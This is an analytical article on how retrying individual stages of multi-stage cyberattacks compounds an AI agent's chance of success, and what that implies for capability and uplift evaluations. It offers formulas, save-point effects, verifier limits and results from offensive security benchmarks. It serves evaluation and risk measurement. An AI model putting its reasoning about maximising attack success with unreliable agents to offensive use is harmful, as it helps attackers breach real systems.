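# Retrying attack stages separately: what it means for measuring AI capability and uplift on long attack chains

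## What does it mean to retry an attack stage by stage?

Many attacks, on computer networks and elsewhere, consist of stages that must all succeed in order. Retrying such an attack stage by stage means repeating only the stage that failed and keeping the progress made before it. This matters for AI safety testing, in which developers and government institutes set AI agents (language models that use tools and act over many steps without a person directing each one) to work on simulated attacks. They often report how frequently an agent completes the whole attack in one attempt. An agent that scores low on this measure may still be very useful to someone who can retry individual stages.

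In a hypothetical example, an evaluator tests an agent three times on a three-stage attack. Whenever the agent fails a stage, the evaluator gives it the output that stage should have produced, so that the agent can still attempt the later stages.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Run 2 | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Run 3 | pass | pass | fail | fail |

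No run succeeds, so the completion rate is zero out of three. But the agent passes each stage in two of the three runs. Someone who took stage 1 from run 2, stage 2 from run 3 and stage 3 from run 1 would have a complete attack, if the pieces fit together.

The evaluator's help changes what the grid can show. Without it, run 1 would have ended at stage 1 and run 2 at stage 2. The only try at stage 3 would have been the failure in run 3, so nobody could assemble a complete attack from the results. The score would still be zero out of three. But an attacker in the position of run 3, with two stages done and the results saved, needs only one success at the last stage to complete the attack.

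### Chains, stages and attempts

A *chain* is an attack made of n stages that must all succeed, in order. The security industry has long described intrusions this way. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, starts from a standard seven-stage model that runs from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective.

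Defenders have drawn some comfort from the length of the chain. In TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), Richard Bejtlich coined the phrase "intruder's dilemma" for the idea that the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to begin a response. Security Magazine applies the argument to stages, saying that the attacker must complete all of them, while a defender who interferes with one foils the attack and forces the attacker to adjust tactics. But a long chain is a much weaker barrier if an interrupted attacker loses only one try than if they lose all their progress.

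A *stage* is a part of the chain that someone can attempt and judge by itself. An *attempt* is one try at one stage. A *run* is an agent's single pass at the chain, starting from the first stage and scored as a whole. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

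An attempt can be hard to distinguish from a run in practice, because an agent in a long run may notice a failure and try again by itself. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per run, which is enough for many stage retries, and results were still improving at that limit. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capability, cautions that using more tokens within one run is comparable to using more across several runs only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later, such as how it will be scored. A success rate for a stage therefore means little unless the evaluator states how many tokens an agent may use on one attempt.

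The *stage success rate*, p, is the probability that one attempt at a stage succeeds, given that the earlier stages are done. Without that condition, dividing completions by all runs would count failures at earlier stages against later ones. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints in simulated security tasks to separate runs that never reached the point where a skill was needed from runs that reached it and failed. In many of the runs where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to fail at reusing information from earlier in the task, it had never come across that information. When it had, it generally went on to finish.

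The *bottleneck stage* is the stage whose low success rate limits the whole chain. Rodriguez and colleagues use "bottleneck" somewhat more broadly, for any stage that is significantly difficult for the attacker, including in the time, effort or knowledge it requires.

How much progress an attacker loses after a failure is separate from how often failures happen. Under *full reset*, any failure sends the attacker back to the first stage. Under *full retention*, the attacker loses only the failed attempt and keeps all completed stages. These are the two ends of a range, and real targets vary in where they fall on it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between environments that an attacker can restore or duplicate, such as a program file on the attacker's own machine, and environments where past actions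 have lasting effects, such as a login page that locks an account after repeated failures. The two distinctions are not the same, because the attacker's mistakes may have lasting effects on a live network that also preserves the access already won.

B is the total number of attempts available for the chain, limited in practice by the attacker's money and time. A *verifier* is whatever the attacker uses to check whether a stage has succeeded. *Recombination* means building a completed chain from successes in different attempts or runs, as in the grid.

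### Counting success over several tries

Researchers have a standard measure for repeated tries, which they usually apply to whole tasks. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. The usual way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. An evaluator collects m samples of the model's work on one task, with m at least as large as k, and counts the c samples that succeed. The estimate is

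pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction gives the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain nothing but failures. Suppose that an agent succeeds in 4 of 10 tries, and that k is 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three tries, and C(6, 3) = 20 of them consist of failures alone. So pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83%, against 40% for a single try.

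Chen and colleagues warn that putting the observed rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate, which for k above 1 is too low on average. Here the formula gives 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. In their own results, repeated sampling raised the share of 164 programming problems that Codex solved from 28.8% with one sample per problem to 70.2% with 100.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for using the estimator. The samples must be independent draws from the model, and m must be reasonably large relative to k. The paper also objects to counting the test cases of a single submission as samples. Pooling the nine cells of the grid would be a similar mistake, because the three stages are different tasks, so each column needs its own count. Even with separate counts, three samples per stage support only weak conclusions. If two of the three tries succeed, the formula gives a pass@2 of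 100%, because every pair of tries includes at least one success.

pass@k also takes a verifier for granted. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of k samples when an oracle that knows the tests does the picking, and they measured what the oracle is worth. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples it solved 77.5% when the tests made the choice, but only 44.5% when the choice fell on the sample to which the model itself had assigned the highest average probability. Most of the gain from repetition, in other words, needs someone or something that can recognise a success. Wei and colleagues argue that attackers on computer systems usually have this, because unauthorised access or a piece of extracted data makes it plain that an attack has worked.

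### Why a firm and an attacker read the same results differently

A firm that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to work every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, therefore introduced a counterpart to pass@k called pass^k, the probability that all k tries succeed. With c successes in m tries, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(m, k). For the agent with 4 successes in 10 tries, 4 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is about 3%. From the same ten tries, pass@3, the probability that at least one of three tries succeeds, is 83%.

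Stronger models have not closed this gap. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 78.7% of cases but handled all ten instances of a recurring task for only 40.6% of task types. The paper notes that an automation that works four times in five still needs a supervisor. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 38% of practitioners ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, far ahead of compliance or governance.

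An attacker may need only one success. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an analysis by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber capabilities, calculates the expected cost of getting one. If a model succeeds in 1% of runs and each run costs $1, a success costs about $100 on average. In one of Irregular's own challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or about $224 per success. Many criminals could afford that, even though a firm would reject an agent that fails so often.

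*Claw-Eval* (2026) made agents' tools fail at random in up to 60% of calls. The share of tasks solved in all three tries dropped sharply, while the share solved at least once in three tries stayed nearly flat. The failures made the agents much less reliable for a firm that needs them to work every time, but made little difference to anyone who could try three times and needed only one success.

Retrying a stage still helps only if the attacker has some chance of completing it. On *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three tries, and 31% on all three. It solved none of another group of 18 tasks in three tries each, though three failures don't prove that a model will never succeed.

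There is also a serious argument that attackers will avoid erratic tools, because attacks often require stealth and discipline, and costly or failure-prone systems are poorly suited to both. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) presents this argument and responds that phishing kits and other early tools were also unreliable but still succeeded at scale. This precedent does not settle the matter for every kind of attacker. Irregular makes a more useful distinction. Someone who targets many weakly guarded systems can tolerate failures, but for a state-backed group with one sensitive target, a single failure may alert the defenders and permanently end its chance of getting in.

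A low completion rate on a long task is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could do with the agent. One reason is that most studies include few runs. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) cites a survey which found that studies of AI attackers typically report 1 to 10 runs per model. An agent with a 1% success rate has about a 90% chance of failing every one of ten runs. Low token limits can also hide ability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found higher success rates when evaluators let the agents use more tokens.

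The main difficulty is the score itself, and more runs or larger budgets would not remove it. Another agent might pass stages 1 and 3 in every run but never pass stage 2. Like the agent in the grid, it would complete zero of three runs and pass six of nine stage tests. But the agent in the grid has shown that it can do every part of the attack, while the other has yet to pass stage 2 despite retries. Readers can't tell the two apart if an evaluator publishes only the completion rate or only the average number of stages passed.

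The choice of score also affects *uplift*, which is how much an AI system improves an attacker's results over the same attacker without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as the performance of a person with AI divided by the performance of a person alone. A value of 1 means no improvement. If the person alone would achieve nothing, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as the sign of a new capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the same ratio for the expected probability that an attack succeeds. This ratio can differ depending on whether success means finishing in one run or finishing within B attempts with completed stages kept. The word "uplift" can refer to either, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a primary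 term partly because it leaves open what a study estimates.

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which enables more people to carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases scale and speed. When stages can be retried separately, throughput uplift may also produce capability uplift. An attacker who keeps every success may, with enough cheap and rapid attempts, complete a chain that they could not have completed before.

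How much more likely is an attacker to complete a chain by retrying each stage and keeping what worked than by repeating whole runs on the same budget? And what must evaluators record during a test, besides whether each run reached the end, to estimate the chance of success with stage-by-stage retries?

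## How much better do stage retries compound than whole-run retries?

Even on a chain of only five stages, retrying stages separately instead of restarting the whole run can turn an attack that usually fails into one that almost always works. Suppose each stage succeeds 50% of the time. An agent then completes the chain in about 3% of runs, and an evaluator who watches ten runs has a 73% chance of seeing no completion. Because most runs end early, those ten runs contain only about 19 attempts at individual stages. An attacker who can make 20 such attempts, and keeps every success, has a 99.4% chance of completing the chain.

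These figures assume that attempts are independent, so one result does not change the chance of the next, and that the attacker always knows whether a stage has succeeded. Both assumptions often fail in real attacks.

### From one run to many

If the stages have success rates p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the probability that a single run completes the chain is their product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

When all the rates equal p, this is pⁿ, which shrinks quickly even for a reliable agent. At 99% per step, it falls below one half at 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats this calculation only as a baseline, because real agents sometimes recover from errors and errors at different steps may be related.

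An attacker can respond to a low P by repeating the whole run. All k runs fail with probability (1 − P)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − P)^k

Alternatively, the attacker can make up to k tries at each stage and keep the first success. The chain is then complete if every stage succeeds at least once:

[1 − (1 − p₁)^k] × [1 − (1 − p₂)^k] × … × [1 − (1 − pₙ)^k]

Each bracket is the pass@k of one stage. With five stages that each have a 50% chance of success and k = 4, whole-run retries succeed 11.9% of the time and stage retries succeed 72.4% of the time.

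Stage retries have the largest relative advantage over whole-run retries when success is rare. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks made of two subproblems that a language model must both solve. If each subproblem is so hard that even k tries seldom solve it, the chance that at least one of k runs solves both is about 1/k of the chance that each is solved in some run, not necessarily the same one. The same reasoning extends to n stages. Giving every stage k tries makes each stage about k times as likely to succeed and the whole chain about kⁿ times as likely, whereas k whole runs make the chain about k times as likely to succeed. Stage retries are therefore better by a factor of about k^(n−1).

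A large factor does not make the attack likely, though. With five stages that each have a 1% chance of success, and ten tries, the approximation gives a factor of 10,000 and the exact formulas give about 8,000. But the attack's chance of success only rises from about one in a billion with ten whole runs to about eight in a million with ten tries per stage.

The table shows how many attempts are needed, at minimum, for a 95% chance of success when every stage succeeds half the time.

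| Stages | Whole runs needed | Tries allowed per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 7 |
| 10 | 3,067 | 8 |
| 20 | about 3.1 million | 9 |

With whole-run retries, doubling the number of stages roughly squares 1/P, the average number of runs per completion. With stage retries, it only doubles the number of places where the attack can get stuck, but one extra try per stage halves the chance of getting stuck at each. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that the number of tries per step needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of steps, provided that the check on each step lets through few enough errors.

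Most stages don't use all the tries allowed. In a hypothetical example from Liu and colleagues, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all candidate results, and the solver may make up to 12 attempts per step. That allows 1,200 attempts in total, but the solver uses fewer than 200 on average and finishes correctly with probability above 95%, even after a small allowance for errors that the check misses. With only one attempt per step and a 50% chance of passing each, the chance of completing all 100 steps would be less than 1 in 10³⁰.

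### Why recombination never does worse

The formulas assume independence, but the ranking of the two methods holds without it. In a grid of runs and stages like the earlier one, with every cell filled in, whole-run retries succeed if at least one row contains only passes. Recombination succeeds if every column contains at least one pass.

If one run passes every stage, then every stage has been passed at least once. So recombination succeeds whenever whole-run retries do, and its probability of success can't be lower. This holds even if the passes cluster in a few good runs or failures at one stage tend to accompany failures at another. Liu and colleagues prove the two-stage version this way, without assuming independence. They also show that under independence, recombination is strictly more likely to succeed as long as there are at least two runs and neither subproblem is certain or impossible.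 For example, if the first run of a two-stage chain passes only stage 1 and the second passes only stage 2, recombination succeeds but whole-run retries fail.

Two conditions remain. The same grid must apply to both methods, meaning that an attempt at a stage by itself has the same result it would have had within a whole run. The successes must also fit together, so that the output of stage 1 from one run can serve as the input to stage 2 from another. If a password found in one run has expired by the next, the columns still contain passes but the attacker has no working chain.

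Strong dependence between stages can also eliminate the advantage. If every run either passes all the stages or fails all of them, a grid with a pass in every column must also have a row of passes, so the two methods succeed equally often.

Reliability engineers reached the same result when they asked where to put spare parts. Consider a machine with two components that must both work, each with a 90% chance of working, and one spare of each. If we use the spares to build a second complete machine, at least one machine works with probability 96.4%. If each spare instead backs up its own component, the machine works with probability 98.0%, because it can combine the first component of one set with the second component of the other. Engineers call this the Barlow–Proschan principle. The original result concerned independent components, but *Barlow and Proschan principle for coherent systems*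 (You and Li, 2025) proves that a system with component-level redundancy lasts at least as long, in a probabilistic sense, as one with whole-system redundancy, even when component lifetimes are dependent and differ from one another.

In this comparison, attempts correspond to spares and stages to components. The analogy is not exact, because these spares run at the same time, while an attacker usually makes attempts one after another. This difference matters once attempts are limited.

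### The same number of attempts

Four whole runs of a five-stage chain and four tries at each stage can both use up to 20 stage attempts, but neither normally uses all 20. A run that fails at stage 1, for example, uses only one. For a fair comparison, both attackers should have the same total budget of B stage attempts and be free to use all of it.

Under full reset, completing a chain with equal stage success rates means getting n successes in a row somewhere within B attempts. This is an old problem in probability, and Drekic and Spivey (2021), in *On the Number of Trials Needed to Obtain k Consecutive Successes*, derive an exact formula for the distribution of the number of trials. For calculation, a recurrence such as the one in MathPages' *Bernoulli Trials* is easier. Let R(b) be the probability of having finished within b attempts. Then R(b) is zero when b is less than n, R(n) = pⁿ,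 and after that

R(b) = R(b − 1) + pⁿ(1 − p)[1 − R(b − n − 1)]

The added term is the probability of finishing exactly at attempt b. For that to happen, the last n attempts must all succeed, the attempt just before them must fail, and the attacker must not have finished earlier.

Under full retention the successes need not be consecutive. The attacker completes the chain if at least n of the B attempts succeed, which has the binomial probability

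Σ C(B, j) p^j (1 − p)^(B − j), summed over j from n to B

For five stages at 50%, the two rules give these completion probabilities:

| Attempts available (B) | Full reset | Full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 10.9% | 62.3% |
| 20 | 25.0% | 99.4% |
| 40 | 46.8% | over 99.99% |

With only five attempts, every one must succeed, so keeping progress makes no difference. It starts to help as soon as the budget allows retries. To reach a 95% chance of completion, the attacker needs 16 attempts under full retention and 178 under full reset.

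The average number of attempts until completion has a simple form under either rule. A run under full reset always includes a first attempt, includes a second with probability p₁, a third with probability p₁p₂, and so on. It succeeds with probability P, so the attacker needs 1/P runs on average. The expected number of attempts is therefore

(1 + p₁ + p₁p₂ + … + p₁p₂…pₙ₋₁) / P

which for equal rates simplifies to (p⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − p). In the five-stage example, a run lasts 1.94 attempts on average and the attacker needs 32 of them, which makes 62 attempts. Under full retention each stage takes 1/p attempts on average, so the chain takes n/p, or 10 attempts here. Cut the Knot's *Waiting for Multiple Heads* derives the same expression for the number of coin flips needed to collect a given number of heads.

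The grid argument also applies when budgets are equal. Suppose each stage's column lists the results of its successive attempts, fixed in advance. An attacker under full retention stops at the first pass in each column. An attacker under full reset must also reach the first pass in every column to finish, and usually has to repeat stages that have already succeeded. Full retention therefore never takes more attempts than full reset on the same columns.

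How many attempts an agent saves by keeping its progress depends on how often stages fail. With five stages that each succeed 99% of the time, the expected number of stage attempts is 5.15 under full reset and 5.05 under full retention, so an agent that rarely fails gains little. The savings are large for agents that fail often, but not always, at each stage, and whose whole-run scores are therefore close to zero.

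### Save points

Some chains fall between full reset and full retention because they have a few *save points*, where a later failure can't undo the progress already made. The attacker then needs an unbroken run of successful stages only from one save point to the next, and the total expected effort is the sum over these stretches.

A chain of six stages, each with a 50% chance of success, takes 126 stage attempts on average if every failure restarts the chain. A single save point halfway splits the chain into two stretches of three stages, which take an average of 14 attempts each, or 28 in total. Saving progress after every stage lowers the average to 12. The single save point therefore eliminates 98 of the 114 attempts that saving after every stage would eliminate.

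Its position matters. A save point after the first stage leaves a stretch of five and a total of 64 attempts, and one after the second leaves a total of 36. The longest stretch dominates the cost. In general, with save points after every m stages, the expected number of attempts is

(n/m) × (p⁻ᵐ − 1)/(1 − p)

The total length n is only a multiplier, while m is in the exponent, so the difference between the rules is enormous when stages are hard. If each of the six stages succeeds 10% of the time instead of 50%, the chain takes about 1.1 million attempts with no saved progress, 2,220 with one save point halfway and 60 with full retention.

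Herbert Simon used this effect in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) to explain why complex systems so often consist of stable parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the unit she is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimated that Tempus would take "about four thousand times as long" per watch as Hora.

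The exact formula gives a ratio of about 2,000, half of Simon's, but his point still holds. Tempus needs about 2.3 million part placements per watch, and Hora needs about 1,170 for the 111 units of ten. Simon counted the work lost in each interruption, about 100 parts for Tempus and five for Hora. But Hora completes nine in ten tries at a unit, using all ten parts each time, so an average try uses nearly ten parts, not five.

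Hora's result is also close to the best possible. If every part stayed in place once fitted, a watch would still take about 1,010 placements. Save points ten parts apart are enough because a stretch of ten succeeds 90% of the time. At a 50% success rate per part, the same stretch would take 2,046 placements on average, against 20 if each part stayed in place. An attacker with an unreliable agent therefore needs save points much closer together than one with a reliable agent.

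Language models have shown the same effect on harmless tasks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a system called MAKER to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the solution takes over a million moves. MAKER assigned each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and sampled answers until one led every other by three votes. It then passed the resulting position on to the next call. The system finished without an error. The paper's cost analysis has the same form as the formula above. With a check after every step, the expected cost of a task with s steps grows in proportion to s ln s. If the checks are further apart, the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps between them.

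The puzzle was favourable because the prompts contained the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out, and because a wrong answer had no consequence beyond the price of the call. Voting can replace a verifier only if the correct answer is more common than any wrong one. Someone who can recognise a success directly needs the correct answer to appear only once, so they can use a model that succeeds at a stage one time in a hundred.

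*REPOT* (2026) measures how much a save point helps beyond an error message alone. A language model writes a plan, and a program carries it out action by action until one fails. The model then gets one chance to repair the rest of the plan, starting from the last confirmed state. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the model recovered from 80.7% of them this way, compared with 20.7% when it received only the error message. Since *REPOT* allows only one repair, the difference comes from the saved state rather than extra tries.

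### When success is rare

For dangerous chains, evaluators often care about small probabilities, where the exact formulas hide the pattern. Two approximations, which Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, state for chains with equal success rates, make it visible:

Full reset: B pⁿ

Full retention: (Bp)ⁿ / n!

Under full reset, a sequence of n consecutive successes could begin at about B places, and each such sequence has probability pⁿ. Under full retention, the n successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts, so there are about Bⁿ/n! ways to place them, each again with probability pⁿ.

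Doubling the budget therefore doubles the chance of completion under full reset but multiplies it by 2ⁿ under full retention, or by 32 for a five-stage chain. Doubling the stage success rate p multiplies the chance by 2ⁿ under both rules, so a better agent helps equally under either. The ratio of the two approximations is B^(n−1)/n!, so the relative advantage of keeping progress grows with the budget B and also depends on the number of stages n, but not on p.

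Both approximations require a large budget and a small p. The full-reset approximation also requires Bpⁿ to be small, which means that completing the whole chain remains unlikely. The full-retention approximation requires Bp to be small, which is much stricter because even one successful stage must be unlikely within the entire budget. Five stages at 10% with 50 attempts meet the full-reset condition, and the approximation of 0.05% is close to the exact 0.04%. But Bp is 5, so the full-retention formula gives 26, which can't be a probability, while the exact figure is 57%.

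An analyst who finds a chain nearly impossible under full reset can't assume that success is also rare under full retention. In this example, the same agent's chance of success on the same budget rises from about 1 in 2,400 under full reset to better than even under full retention.

### Shared budgets and fixed quotas

The 57% assumes that the attacker can use the 50 attempts on whichever stages need them. If each of the five stages instead gets a fixed quota of ten tries, the total is the same, but the chain's probability of success falls to (1 − 0.9¹⁰)⁵, or about 12%. Under fixed quotas, a stage that succeeds on its second try leaves eight tries unused, even if another stage has failed all ten of its own. A shared budget lets the attacker use those eight tries on the stage that is still failing.

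A shared budget of n × k attempts never does worse than a quota of k tries on each of n stages, because an attacker who finishes every stage within its quota has used at most n × k attempts. The benefit of sharing is smaller when stages are easier. With 20 attempts on five stages that each have a 50% success rate per try, the chance of finishing is 72.4% with a quota of four tries per stage and 99.4% with a shared budget.

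Some evidence suggests that the principle holds for language models on ordinary tasks. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), a paper modeling agents whose failures make later tries less likely to succeed, cites work on multi-stage tasks and web agents in which adaptive budgets outperformed uniform ones.

Evaluators usually test with fixed quotas because they want the same number of results for every stage. An evaluator who tries each of the five stages ten times and multiplies the pass@10 values is estimating the 12%. Even if each value were exactly right, the product would be well below the 57% available to an attacker who could move the same 50 attempts between stages.

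### One very hard stage

Neither kind of retry helps much when one stage almost never succeeds. Suppose a chain has four stages with a 50% success rate and a fifth with a 0.1% success rate, and each stage gets ten tries. The chance of passing all four easy stages is 99.6%, but the chance of passing the hard one is only 1.0%, so the chance of completing the chain is also about 1.0%. Pooling the 50 tries across stages, instead of fixing ten for each, raises this to about 4%, because the easy stages use only about eight tries and leave the rest for the hard one.

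This limit holds even when outcomes are not independent. The attacker must pass the bottleneck stage at least once to complete the chain, so the chain's chance of success can't exceed the chance of passing that stage in the tries allowed. Averaging the success rates across stages hides this limit. The five rates here average 40%, which sounds more dangerous than five stages at 10%, but with ten tries per stage, the chain of 10% stages is about twelve times as likely to succeed.

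Keeping progress still reduces the number of attempts needed to get past a bottleneck. Under full retention, the chain takes 1,008 attempts on average, of which 1,000 go to the hard stage. Under full reset, it takes about 16,000 if the hard stage comes first and 31,000 if it comes last. The number is higher when the hard stage comes last because the attacker has to complete the four easy stages again before each new try at it. Under full retention, the order of the stages doesn't change the expected number of attempts.

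Whether needing 1,000 attempts at one stage is a serious obstacle depends on how much each attempt costs and whether the target allows that many. Ten failed tests would not reveal whether a stage is this hard or impossible for the agent. The difference matters because enough retries will get the agent past the stage only if success is possible.

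## When do stage retries stop helping?

The calculations so far assume that the attacker can recognise a success, try again from the same position after a failure, and use the result of one stage in the next. They also assume that a failure is no evidence about whether the next attempt will succeed. If any of these assumptions is false, extra attempts may stop helping long before the chain is complete.

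### Recognising a success

Suppose each stage of a five-stage chain succeeds 10% of the time, and the attacker's verifier accepts every success and one failure in ten. In 100 attempts at a stage, it accepts the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures, so 10 of the 19 accepted results, or 53%, are real.

More attempts don't raise the share of accepted results that are real, because the attacker stops at the first accepted result and moves on. The chance that all five accepted results are real is (10/19)⁵, or about 4%. With an unlimited budget, the attacker will always appear to finish the chain, but about 96% of the time at least one stage will have failed.

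In general, if a verifier accepts all successes and a share f of failures, the share of accepted results that are real is

p / [p + f(1 − p)]

The table applies this to a verifier that accepts one failure in ten.

| Stage success rate | Accepted results that are real | Chance of five real results in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 62% |
| 10% | 53% | 4% |
| 1% | 9% | about 1 in 150,000 |

The same verifier does far more damage at low success rates, because a weak agent produces many more failures for each success. Weak agents also depend most on retries.

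The 4% limit applies only if the attacker never discovers the error. Suppose the attacker can tell at the end whether the whole attack has worked, and starts again from the first stage if it hasn't. If no real success can follow a false one, a real completion takes about 1,000 stage attempts on average. A perfect verifier would reduce this to 50, while full reset would raise it to about 111,000. So even a poor check between stages can save the attacker many attempts if the check at the end is reliable.

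An attacker may also suspect an error in the previous stage sooner, when the next stage keeps failing. But if the next stage has a 10% success rate, it will fail ten times in a row 35% of the time even when the previous stage succeeded. The chance doesn't fall below 1% until 44 failures in a row.

Stage retries can do worse than whole-run retries when the attacker has no way to discover errors. An attacker who repeats whole runs and checks only the final outcome has a one in 100,000 chance of success per run, but the chance of at least one success grows with every run. After about 4,100 runs, it passes the 4% at which stage retries level off. The earlier proof that recombination never does worse assumes that the attacker can recognise which attempts succeeded.

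Researchers have seen a similar reversal in mathematics. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* compares repeated sampling of whole solutions with a search in which a verifier selects promising partial solutions. The search does better with few samples, but its advantage shrinks with more samples, and eventually repeated sampling does better. The paper attributes this to verifiers that rank solutions wrongly and discard valid ones. The experiments used two small models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on two sets of mathematics problems.

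### How much imperfect checks cost in practice

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of false acceptances on programming tasks. They let language models retry each task until a program passed the task's standard tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to check whether the accepted program was correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the larger set. For several of these models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from OpenAI's GPT-4o, no matter how many retries were allowed.

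One of the faulty programs was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list. It also turned decimals into whole numbers, which the standard tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Running the same tests again would not have helped, and neither would a different check that misses the same errors. A second check is valuable if its errors are independent of the first one's. In the five-stage example, two independent checks that each accept one failure in ten would together accept one in a hundred, and the chance of five real results in a row would rise from 4% to 65%.

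The share of false acceptances also grew with the number of tries. In the five-stage example, that share stays constant because every attempt has the same chance of success. Stroebl and colleagues found that most tasks were either easy or hard, and that the models solved the easy ones within a few tries. Most of the remaining tasks were hard, and an accepted program was more likely to be wrong on these.

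The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, show how quickly accepted programs become less reliable with each retry. The model solved easy tasks, which made up 58% of the total, in 87% of tries and hard ones in 13%, and the standard tests accepted a quarter of its wrong programs. At these rates, a program accepted on the first try is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second try and 42% on the third. An attacker who doesn't know which stages the agent can complete should likewise trust a late success less than an early one.

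Whether the risk of a false success should limit an attacker's retries depends on how much harm it would do them. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for accepting a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they compared. With larger penalties, it could be zero. But if a false success carries no penalty, trying again always increases the chance of finding a real one, up to the limit set by the verifier. This is close to the situation of an attacker who loses only a little computing time on a false success, but not of one who reveals their presence by acting on it.

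All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably solve most of the tasks on the first try. But the limit follows from the rate of false acceptances, not from the model's age.

The gap between producing a correct answer and recognising one can be even larger than it was for Codex. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct tried mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. It produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 tries and to 98.44% with 10,000. But when a single answer had to be chosen, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the extra tries raised the best method's success rate only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

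An attacker's verifier is probably better at some stages than at others. The exercises that Wei and colleagues used have perfect verifiers, because the agent submits a hidden piece of text and the environment confirms whether it is right. The final stage of a real attack may offer an equally clear signal, but an intermediate stage may not. For example, an attacker who is gathering information may be unable to tell whether something important is missing.

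### Returning to the state before the failure

When a verifier shows that a stage has failed, the attacker can retry it only if the target allows another attempt. Wei and colleagues call an environment *non-stateful* if the attacker can restore or duplicate it, and *stateful* if past actions have lasting effects. They use pass@k for non-stateful environments and pass@1 for stateful ones, where they assume the attacker has only one chance.

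Their study measured how much a persistent attacker with a small budget could improve an agent. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an openly available model that Alibaba released in 2024. The tasks came from three collections of security exercises: InterCode CTF, based on a competition for high-school students; NYU CTF, from a university competition; and Cybench, from four other competitions. The attacker had no help from a stronger model or a human expert, but could give the agent more tries or longer tries, revise its instructions after each failure, train it further on its own successes, or redesign its workflow.

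More tries and longer tries both raised scores on all three collections, with diminishing returns. The main comparison used 36 tasks from InterCode CTF and a budget of eight hours on one H100 (a powerful Nvidia chip), which came to less than $36. The original agent solved 58% of the tasks on average in a single try. Within the budget, the best option raised this to over 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%.

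This gain comes partly from a better method and partly from more generous counting, since it compares success in any of several tries with success in one. Comparing the methods on the same eight-hour budget is more informative. That budget allowed up to 33 ordinary tries, or at most 15 if the agent revised its instructions after each failure. The agent still scored higher when it revised its instructions.

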